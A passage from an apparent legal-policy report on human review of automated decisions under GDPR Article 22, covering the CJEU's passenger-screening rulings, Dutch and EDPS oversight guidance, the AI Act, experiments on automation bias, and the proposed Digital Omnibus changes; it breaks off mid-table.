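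The AMS's own guidelines would be a doubtful basis, because an authority that writes its own safeguards can also weaken them. The AP's objection to Article 40(2) of the Dutch act also applies to the guidelines. That paragraph tells authorities to take suitable measures to protect people when they automate decisions, but lets them choose the measures. The AP considered it invalid under EU law and said that it must be disregarded, because safeguards are supposed to bind the authority that makes the decisions.

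The general exception in the first paragraph can therefore work only with another law that supplies the safeguards. The AP thought the Dutch General Administrative Law Act was sufficient for many decisions. That act requires authorities to investigate the facts, weigh the interests involved and give reasons, and it allows people to object to a decision. The AP wanted authorities to assess beforehand, for each automated process, whether these general rules protected people well enough. Vulnerable people might need more, such as a chance to speak to the official responsible for their file before a decision.

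The act usually lets people comment before an authority makes an unfavourable decision, but makes an exception for decisions about money if a later objection can completely undo the harm. An automated system has to respect that condition. Suppose software calculates that a woman with €1,500 a month must repay €4,000 of benefits within six weeks. She might have to sell her car and lose her job as a result, and a successful objection three months later would not restore either. In the AP's view, the system must detect such cases and pass them to an official before issuing the demand. It should also look for mistakes that have cost people money, not just those that have cost the state money.

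The state secretaries, however, wrote that Article 40 could remain in use as long as authorities observed sufficient safeguards, and that the Court of Justice had not ruled on national laws that allow exceptions. In SCHUFA, the Court left it to the court in Wiesbaden to assess the German section 31, but it specified what such laws must contain, including measures against errors and discrimination and, as a minimum, the three rights in Article 22(3). The AP, by contrast, thought member states had some freedom to design their own safeguards, although it expected people to have at least these three rights in normal cases.

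To meet these requirements, a law for AMAS would have to state that software may assign job-seekers to groups, which data it may use and what the groups mean for their support. It would require the AMS to test the model for errors and discrimination, for example against women with care duties. Because the score uses health data, the law would also have to meet the stricter conditions in Article 22(4). A job-seeker could then tell an adviser what the software had missed, ask the adviser to reconsider the group and contest the result. Advisers already do much of this under the AMS guidelines, so the law would mainly turn those guidelines into rights that job-seekers can enforce.

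## Air passenger screening: the Court of Justice on human review

Article 22 protects job-seekers and taxpayers, but not air passengers whose bookings the police screen for signs of crime. Police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680), which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR. A further directive, specific to passenger data, requires a person to review every match that the screening software finds. The Court of Justice interpreted that requirement in June 2022 and described what a human reviewer must do in much more detail than it later did in *SCHUFA*.

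### The rules for police data

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with appropriate safeguards, so the police cannot rely on a contract or consent. The safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention, but Article 11 does not mention a right to express a view or contest the decision. Article 11 also bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories of data.

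In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice read a prohibition into Article 22, although the article is worded as a right. Article 11 is expressly worded as a prohibition, and since the EU adopted both laws on the same day, a lawyer could have argued that the difference was deliberate.

Which law applies depends on who processes the data and why. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the Court held that the GDPR covers an airline when it collects booking data and sends them to the authorities. When a police unit screens the data for terrorism or serious crime, the two directives apply instead. Authorities that use passenger data to control borders and combat illegal immigration are also covered by the GDPR. An airline that let its own software turn passengers away could therefore not rely on the police rules to avoid Article 22.

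### How the screening works

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking, including the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. Directive (EU) 2016/681, the PNR Directive, lays down how the authorities may screen these records. A review by the European Commission (2020) describes the process in practice:

1. The airline sends the record to the Passenger Information Unit of the country of departure or arrival, 24 to 48 hours before the flight.
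2. The unit's software compares the record with police databases, such as the Schengen Information System, which lists wanted people and objects, and Interpol's list of lost and stolen travel documents.
3. The software may also apply preset criteria. For example, it may look for passengers who bought a ticket at the last moment, in cash, for a route that drug traffickers often use.
4. If the software finds a match, an employee of the unit reviews it individually.
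5. If the employee confirms the match, the unit passes the data to the police, customs or another competent authority, which decides what to do.

Database matches identify people the police are already looking for. In one of the Commission's examples, a match gave the police time to prepare to arrest a fugitive, sentenced to six years for drug offences, as soon as he landed. The preset criteria are meant to identify people the police do not know, such as a passenger whose luggage does not suit the length of the trip.

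Employees review only the matches, so they can clear an innocent passenger but cannot find a trafficker whom the software missed.

### Opinion 1/15 on the agreement with Canada

The Court first dealt with this kind of screening in Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, on a planned agreement to send European passenger data to Canada. According to its press release, the Court accepted that Canada could receive the data of all passengers, because automated analysis was meant to identify risks from people unknown to the authorities. But it found the agreement's provisions on sensitive data incompatible with fundamental rights.

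The Court also noted that automated analysis has a margin of error. According to Verfassungsblog's summary of paragraph 173, any positive result therefore needs "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before the authorities take a measure that harms the passenger.

The PNR Directive had contained a similar rule since 2016. The opinion made it harder for the EU to drop the rule, because the Court derived it from fundamental rights. European data protection authorities also saw implications for the rest of the directive. According to the EDPB, they told the Commission in April 2018 that the opinion had exposed shortcomings in other passenger data laws.

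### Five wrong matches in six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the PNR Directive. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, including whether the directive was valid. On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by interpreting many of its provisions narrowly.

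In paragraph 106 of the judgment, the Court stated that individual review had shown that at least five out of six matches were wrong in 2018 and 2019. It cited the Commission's 2020 review, which gives the figures as percentages of all passengers screened. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of them, and the units passed on 0.11%. For 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%.

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
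|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped after review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of matches dropped | 84% | 81% |

The Court's figure of "at least" five out of six (83.3%) is right for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019. Rounding does not explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded figures for 2019 would give just over 82%. The Court's argument would have been the same with four out of five.

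The figure shows how many matches the reviewers dropped, which is not quite the same as how many were wrong. A reviewer may have cleared a real trafficker by mistake. Probably more often, the unit passed on the data of a passenger who turned out to be innocent, because confirming a match only means that the person deserves a closer look.

The share also varies between countries. In Germany, the software produced 111,588 matches in 2019, and reviewers dropped 98% of them, leaving 1,960, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). Many false matches arose because names were spelled alike and the booking data often contained no date of birth.

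Even good software would produce many false matches, because very few passengers are criminals. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and the software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It then flags about 5,000 innocent people along with the 90, so 98% of its matches are wrong. The digital rights network EDRi made this point about base rates in *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, a comment on the opinion that preceded the judgment.

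The Court accepted that so many errors made the screening less useful, but did not consider it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified passengers who presented a risk. It added that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human review. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), EDRi regretted that the Court had upheld the directive.

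Human review does not undo all the harm of a false match. In 2019, officials examined the bookings of about 4,800 people per million passengers and then took no further action. Review by an employee helps a refused borrower, but it intruded further on these passengers' private lives. The Court counted this careful analysis of their data among the effects of the automated screening.

### What the reviewer must do

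The directive requires only that someone review each match individually and by non-automated means. An employee who clicked "confirm" on every match might claim to meet that requirement. The Court ruled this out by requiring each member state to lay down clear and precise rules for the reviewers, and each unit to give them objective criteria.

Under these criteria, reviewers must check whether the match really concerns somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. They must also check whether the software, its criteria and its databases have produced a discriminatory result. The unit may not pass the data on if nothing supports a reasonable suspicion or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory.

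Suppose the software flags a woman because she bought her ticket the evening before a flight on a route that traffickers use. The booking history shows that the airline had cancelled her original flight that afternoon. The reviewer drops the match because the cancellation explains the late purchase. A colleague who receives an identical case should do the same, since the Court also requires uniform practice within the unit, mainly to prevent discrimination.

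The reviewer must also document the review so that the unit and outside supervisors can later check whether it was lawful. If the records show 20 similar false matches in a month, the unit can change its criteria to take cancelled flights into account. The Court expects units to learn from experience in this way, and to include circumstances that count for a passenger as well as against.

When the police or customs decide how to act, they must consider the result of the human review and, "where applicable", prefer it to the automated result. This rule may have little practical effect if the unit does its job, because the police should never receive a match that a reviewer has rejected. It matters more when the reviewer confirms only part of a match. If the software flagged a man for both a suspicious route and a stolen credit card, and the reviewer found that the card was his own, the police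 could not treat him as a suspected card thief based on the software's result.

Even after a proper review, the authorities must give a passenger enough understanding of how the preset criteria, the programs and the reviewers' criteria work to decide whether to go to court. They need not disclose the preset criteria at that stage. In court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the preset criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where this would threaten state security.

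### Why self-learning systems are excluded

The Court also held that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. Its first reason was the wording of the directive, which requires criteria to be "pre-determined". If software raises the weight of a cash payment from 10 points to 25 based on the week's bookings, nobody determined the new weight beforehand.

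Its second reason was that such systems are opaque. If nobody can find out why a program matched a passenger, the reviewer cannot check whether the match is justified, and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court. The Court thought this could make human review pointless. It followed its Advocate General, who, EDRi reports, had stressed that human review is effective only if the reason for a match is understandable.

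The two reasons cover slightly different systems. Engineers could train a neural network on old bookings, fix its weights and have the unit approve it. Its criteria would literally be predetermined, but a reviewer might still not know why it had flagged someone. The Court did not expressly discuss such a fixed model, but its second reason suggests that a unit may not use one unless reviewers can understand the matches. The Dutch authority takes a similar position on selecting tax returns.

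Software may still help people write the criteria. The directive allows units to create or update them by analysing past passenger data. For example, a program could detect that smugglers have switched to a different airport and propose a new rule for staff to test and approve.

### How member states have applied the judgment

According to the European Commission, all participating member states had put the duty to review matches into national law by 2020. But three had not correctly adopted all the supporting rules on what units must record, and four had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria. The judgment then added requirements for the quality of the review that most of the national legislatures could hardly have anticipated.

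Nearly three years later, in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the EDPB still found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" overall, although some countries had begun to adapt. It urged governments to change both their laws and their practice, and noted that national data protection authorities could take action against those that did not comply.

Most of the statement covers other parts of the judgment, such as the limits on screening flights within the EU and on keeping all passengers' data for more than six months. The EU's new rules on advance passenger information, Regulation (EU) 2025/13, include criteria for selecting flights within the EU, and the EDPB considers these criteria consistent with the judgment.

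The EDPB argued that, for automated matches, the facts behind the targeting must be able to support a reasonable suspicion before screening begins. Under this requirement, units could not apply a vague rule to everyone and leave reviewers to sort out the results. The EDPB also recommended clear rules on what passengers can learn about the screening and the review. It did not specify how long a review should take or what training reviewers need. Regulators have said more about both questions under the GDPR.

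### What carries over to Article 22

*Ligue des droits humains* interprets the PNR Directive, so it does not settle what counts as meaningful human involvement under Article 22. But the two laws restrict automated decisions in similar terms, and courts must interpret both in line with the same fundamental rights. A court assessing a lender's or platform's reviewers could reasonably ask whether they had objective criteria, could see why the software flagged someone, and kept records. The Amsterdam court of appeal looked for similar evidence from Uber. Uniform practice is a less reliable sign of meaningful review, because reviewers whose protocol requires them to follow the score will also act alike.

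Reviewers in the passenger units rejected more than 80% of the software's matches, while Polish clerks changed 0.58% of job-seekers' profiles. Unlike the low credit scores in *SCHUFA*, the matches did not determine what happened to most flagged passengers. But a high override rate does not show that reviewers considered each match carefully, because a unit that rejected four out of five at random would have about the same rate.

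A database match, like a tax deduction, is also easier to verify than a credit score. Comparing dates of birth, for example, can show that a passenger is not the wanted man with the same name. Matches based on preset criteria are harder to verify, more like credit scores, but the Commission's figures count both kinds of match together.

The Commission's review is also relevant to the Dutch dispute over tax returns. It gives further checks on arrival or departure as an example of an adverse effect that requires prior human intervention. The Dutch authority thought that a normal tax check did not affect people significantly. A police check at an airport may be more frightening, but a full tax audit usually takes much longer. The Court did not rule on whether an airport check is serious enough, so the comparison weakens the Dutch authority's view but does not refute it.

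The ban on self-learning systems does not apply directly to decisions under Article 22, because that article does not require predetermined criteria. A lender that qualifies for one of the article's exceptions may use a model that updates itself, provided the lender can still explain each decision as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires.

The biggest difference is that a lender can avoid Article 22 and its safeguards by choosing to add a meaningful human review, whereas the PNR Directive requires a review of every match and leaves the unit's other duties in place. After a reviewer confirms a match, the passenger can still demand to know how the system works and have a court examine its criteria.

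## What regulators ask of a human reviewer and what experiments show

The Court of Justice has told the units that screen air passengers what a human reviewer must check and record. It has not done so for lenders, platforms or benefit offices, so detailed guidance on human review under Article 22 comes from data protection authorities and does not bind courts. This guidance also makes assumptions about how reviewers behave, some of which researchers have tested.

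### The Working Party's test

The Article 29 Working Party set out the basic test for human involvement in guidelines it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. It warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated. The controller's data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, should also record how far humans take part in the decision and at what stage.

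A company can prove a reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a CV. It is harder to prove that the reviewer considered the relevant data, and the Working Party did not say what counts as relevant. If only the data the software used is relevant, a reviewer could satisfy the test by rereading that data. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has since taken a broader view.

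### The Dutch guidance

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. Both versions have the same four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP wrote the draft for those who design a review and those who carry it out. It stressed that the draft's many questions were not a checklist, because different questions matter for different decisions.

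Under the first heading, the AP asked what a human adds, including whether reviewers have or can get more information than the algorithm, and whether they could make the decision without it. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision could still count as solely automated. Reviewers also need a general idea of how the algorithm reaches its results. Where one person cannot master both the subject and the software, as may happen in medicine, the AP suggested a team.

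The questions on technology and design concern what reviewers see and in which order. People tend to hold on to the first information they receive, so a reviewer who starts with the label "potential fraudster" will read the rest of the file differently. A risk score shown in red can imply guilt, and a score of 0.5 means little without an explanation. Even sorting people alphabetically by town could lead to more investigations in Amsterdam than in Zoetermeer. The AP asked whether reviewers can correct or add data on the screen, and whether anything interrupts their routine. It suggested adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected, so that reviewers cannot assume every file has a problem.

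On process, the AP asked how much time reviewers usually have, how that time relates to the nature of the decision, how many cases they assess a day and whether there is a daily minimum. It did not set a fixed review time, because the right amount depends on the context. It also considered involvement at an earlier stage more meaningful than a check of finished output, although a thorough analysis at the end can still be enough.

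Reviewers must also be able to use their authority in practice. The AP described a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to change anything in the system. Fear can also keep reviewers from making changes. A trainer warned Polish employment clerks, who almost never changed a profile, not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". The AP therefore asked how often reviewers go against the algorithm and whether doing so has negative consequences for them.

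Governance means that the organisation, not the individual reviewer, remains responsible for the outcome. The AP wanted organisations to write down their policy, involve reviewers in the design and train them. Reviewers should learn how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and trainers should not present it as infallible. An organisation can monitor the process by counting how often reviewers reject a result, which the AP treated as a starting point for further investigation. It can also use what the AP called mystery shopping, inserting misleading data or wrong results to see whether reviewers notice. The AP warned that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, so managers have to be careful how they present the monitoring.

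The final guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), still covers workload, genuine authority to override and the monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the AP's summary of the consultation responses, records that several organisations had asked the AP to clarify the document's legal status and define the terms of Article 22. The AP said in its press release on the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the guidance does not specify when something is a "decision" or when it affects a person significantly.

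### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks for the people affected. The paper is technical and offers no legal interpretation.

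The EDPS gave this last condition more weight than the AP did in its questions. Its example is Robodebt, the Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop a wrong one. But management set targets that rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, which an inspection of their powers alone would not have revealed.

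The EDPS also recommended a presumption of automation, under which an organisation should treat a system as if it decided alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the Court's reasoning in *SCHUFA*. The presumption would put the burden of proof on the organisation, which has the records.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the paper into a self-assessment for EU institutions and is more concrete than the Dutch guidance. It recommends that reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, do no other tasks while they review, and sometimes decide without the software. At least two people should independently check decisions with legal effects, and auditors should examine a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they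 suspect a general fault.

The EDPS added that an institution should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, while the Dutch authority worries about reviewers who rarely intervene. These concerns are compatible, because a very low override rate raises doubts about the reviewers and a very high one raises doubts about the software. A company could therefore face criticism for a rate of 1% or 40%. By the EDPS's standard, the passenger screening software looks poor, because reviewers drop more than 80% of its matches.

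### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act will make some of these recommendations binding for high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

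These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). They were postponed partly because companies were still waiting for the technical standards that will explain how to comply.

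Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, but the AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. People who know about a bias may still have it. A provider could describe automation bias in the manual, and the deployer could repeat the description in a one-hour course, without either finding out whether reviewers had become better at spotting errors. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, concludes that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight.

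Compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act would not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 depends on what the reviewer did in making the decision, and a reviewer who is able to override the system, as Article 14 requires, may never do so.

### A reviewer with 90 seconds a file

Suppose a lender employs Ana to decide on loan applications after its software has scored them. She has six years' experience in lending and may overturn any recommendation. The lender expects her to review 280 files in a seven-hour day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. Her screen opens with a red or green score, and the payslips and bank statements are two clicks away. She can agree by pressing a key, but to disagree she must fill in a form that takes four minutes.

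Ana has the authority and competence that the Working Party requires, but she probably fails its requirement to consider all the relevant data. In 90 seconds she can open a bank statement but can hardly compare it with the application. An experienced person may recognise some odd files quickly, as the lender could argue, but a paid-off loan that a database still lists looks like any other loan until somebody checks the dates.

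The AP's questions point to further problems. Ana sees the score before she has formed a view, and its colour suggests the answer. Disagreeing also takes extra time: if she overturns ten recommendations in a day, the forms take 40 minutes, which leaves her 81 seconds for each of the other 270 files. She can't call applicants. The lender has also set her a minimum workload, although the EDPS wants a maximum.

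The lender might still argue that its system satisfies Article 14, because Ana can override the score and has taken a course on automation bias. The stronger argument against the lender would be that a target of 280 files is hard to reconcile with the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

The lender could give Ana more time without hiring anyone by having her review only the likely refusals. If the software recommends refusing 56 of the 280 applicants, she has seven and a half minutes for each. The screen could show her the documents first and reveal the score only after she enters a provisional view. She could then write one sentence of reasons, whether she agrees or disagrees with the recommendation.

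The automatic approvals would still need an exception, but the lender would have a good argument that Ana's involvement in the refusals is meaningful. It might still lose, because the score could be decisive, as in the Austrian job-seeker case.

The lender could plant errors to test whether Ana catches mistakes, which her override rate doesn't measure. Suppose she overturns 20 of 1,000 refusals, all correctly. She caught 80% of the software's mistakes if it made 25, but only 10% if it made 200. Her override rate is 2% in both cases, and the lender doesn't know how many mistakes the software made. If the lender plants 40 refusals it knows are wrong and she corrects 30, it can estimate that she catches 75% of mistakes, provided the planted ones resemble the real ones.

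### Fair and discriminatory advice in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals who use AI advice prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-stage experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks that represented working and borrowing. In the first, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. One version, which they called generic, used the applicants' gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The fair version left out both characteristics,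 which lowered accuracy to 84.5% in both tasks, from about 91% in hiring and about 92% in lending.

From June to August 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two of these applicants. The researchers assigned 460 to decide without advice, 474 to use the fair system and 477 the generic one. They told the participants whether relying on the system could lead to discrimination and showed how it weighed each characteristic. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed better.

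The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the software gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject useful advice from software, rather than automation bias.

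The discriminatory advice still changed the results. Without advice, the professionals tended to prefer women. With the generic system they preferred men, and its advice also disadvantaged Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

A company whose reviewers rejected 45% of the software's recommendations could easily show that they have real influence, so its decisions would probably fall outside Article 22. The experiment suggests that the software could still make hiring more discriminatory. Evidence of meaningful human involvement therefore does not establish that applicants are protected against discrimination. Applicants might even be worse off, because they would lose the safeguards in Article 22(3).

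Interviews with 13 participants help explain this. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that reviewers often go along with a system's biases when these suit the organisation's norms and objectives. Training individual reviewers would do little to change that.

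The experiment has several limits. The participants came from online panels, saw six characteristics instead of a real file, and earned about €4 to €6. They compared two applicants, whereas a reviewer like Ana has to decide whether one refusal is right. They also knew whether the software used gender and nationality, which a company's reviewer may not know. The researchers did not vary the available time, training or order of information, so the results do not show whether the AP's recommendations would have helped.

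### When officials defer and when they don't

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in 2023 that front-line officials trust an AI recommendation if it confirms their own professional judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this among several studies of selective reliance, in which people follow software in some cases but not others. An official may accept a risk flag without question for a claimant they already suspect, but reject the same flag for someone who seems honest. The rejections would make the official appear independent in the statistics, although the software had mostly strengthened an existing belief.

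The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the Polish clerks, this rate alone does not prove that the officers deferred to the system. It also does not distinguish between officers who raised the risk level in the other 5% of cases and those who lowered it, which matters because raising a woman's risk level may protect her, while lowering it may leave her without help.

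Reviewers may also correct the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, discusses earlier work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If this also happens in lending, reviewers will override the software when it was nearly right and miss its worst errors.

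The same paper describes a more encouraging result from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible child abuse to investigate. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of staff who used a risk score with what the software would have done alone. The staff reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected from 20% to 9%. They looked at each case as a whole, so they could consider things the score left out. The result shows that people can counteract a racial disparity in software's selections, though it does not prove that every changed decision was right.

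The evidence on judges is more mixed. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and several studies report that people frequently override AI recommendations in practice. Research from 2025 found that some judges outperform the algorithm, which is a reason to let them depart from it but also implies that other judges do worse than the algorithm when they depart from it. According to the review, longer sentences for Black defendants suggest that bias may explain some of the departures.

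*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants first made their own identification and then received advice from an AI. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone gave up their own answer for incorrect advice. This happened in 9.0% of cases among the public (143 cases) and 3.9% among the cadets (20 cases). Algorithm aversion was much more common, at about 45% in both groups.

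The difference could mean that military education makes people more careful with software, but cadets also differ from the public in age, selection and motivation, and the researchers did not assign the training at random. The low rates may be partly due to people having to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much this helped. It also did not cover errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the software raised no alarm. A reviewer who approves 280 files a day is especially likely to make that kind of error.

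### Which recommendations have support

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the remedies for automation bias as known. They include asking reviewers for an independent judgment before showing them the recommendation, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. These remedies are sensible, but the evidence for what regulators recommend is uneven.

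| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Let reviewers override the software | Needed for any correction, but insufficient: professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode freely, and discriminatory advice still affected the outcome |
| Give reviewers information the software lacks | The Allegheny result supports this |
| Use override rates as a measure of quality | Weak: people override good advice too, and may miss the worst advice |
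| Train reviewers about automation bias | Indirect: the cadets did better, but nobody assigned the training at random |
| Ask for the reviewer's view first | Plausible: the West Point study used this order but did not compare it with another |
| Explain each recommendation to the reviewer | Mixed |
| Allow enough time | Older aviation research supports this, but the recent experiments did not vary the time |
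| Check for discrimination in the final decisions | The Joint Research Centre's results support this strongly |

Explanations need more care than the guidance suggests. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, they chose significantly worse treatments. Later research by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is difficult and the explanation simple. The difference may depend on whether the reviewer can check the explanation. Ana can verify that an applicant still owes €320 a month on a car loan, but she can do nothing with the information that "payment behaviour" contributed 30% to a refusal.

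In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The Working Party's requirement that reviewers be competent is still necessary, because an untrained person could not read a mammogram at all, but a company cannot treat its reviewers' qualifications as proof that they will notice errors.

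Most of the evidence for planting errors comes from airport security. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they noticed them. The EDPS says this keeps operators attentive. Unlike an X-ray scan, a loan application may have no single right answer, so a lender would have to plant clear mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth or a debt recorded twice. That would test whether reviewers check facts, but not whether they judge applicants well.

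### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green argued that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. In his view, people are generally unable to perform the oversight the rules demand, so requiring it gives a false sense of security. A public authority can answer criticism of a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

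Green is also concerned about who gets blamed. If Ana approves a wrongful refusal, the lender can say she should have noticed the mistake, even though its managers bought the software and gave her 90 seconds. Green and the researcher Ben Wagner discussed this at an EDPS event in September 2024. In its draft guidance, the AP summarised their warning that human intervention can become a sticking plaster on a process that is already broken.

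Green wants public authorities to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan. This would reverse the usual order under Article 22, where an organisation introduces the software, adds a reviewer and defends the arrangement only if somebody challenges it.

The experiments support Green's scepticism, though automation bias is not always the reason. The professionals in Italy and Germany did not obey the software, but this did not prevent discrimination. An authority that overcame automation bias would still have to show that its reviewers improved decisions when they departed from the software.

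But oversight sometimes works. The call screeners in Allegheny County reduced a racial gap, and reviewers in the passenger units stop thousands of false matches from reaching the police. Both groups have information that the software did not use or could not interpret. Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it means that people cannot do this work at all, but it fairly describes many reviewers who have little time and see only a score.

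Human involvement also has a justification that does not depend on accuracy. *Better Together* (2025), an article on fairness in the AI Act, describes it as a normative and political choice that people may want to keep even if software could one day oversee other software. A refused applicant may want to put her case to someone who can understand it and is accountable for the result. This is close to the concern for dignity behind the original French rule. It justifies a conversation with a person who has real authority, but not having Ana review 280 files a day, since none of those applicants ever speaks to her.

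Under the GDPR the controller is responsible for its decisions, and the AP fined Uber, not the people on its fraud team. But the regulation does not stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer. The Platform Work Directive protects oversight staff from punishment for overriding a system, but a company may still blame a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of each failure, including workload and screen design, before anyone blames the operator.

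A strict interpretation of "meaningful" also reduces the risk that human oversight will legitimise a bad system, because a lender whose staff merely approve scores remains bound by Article 22. The risk is greatest where a court accepts a description of the review, as the Amsterdam district court did in the Uber case. Green's demand for evidence in advance would help, and the lender could meet it by running the same test of planted errors before it starts using the software. If Ana and her colleagues corrected only 6 of 40 wrong refusals, the lender would know it could not rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

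## Rewriting the rule: the Digital Omnibus and the British replacement

A lender whose reviewers miss the software's mistakes will struggle to prove meaningful human involvement, so it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. The United Kingdom has gone further, and since 5 February 2026 British organisations have not needed an exception for most automated decisions.

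The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that supporters say the package will save €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act part is already in force, but the GDPR part still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote.

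### The Commission's text, clause by clause

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which replaces the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Element | Current Article 22 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a significant effect | Such a decision may be solely automated "only where" one of three cases applies |
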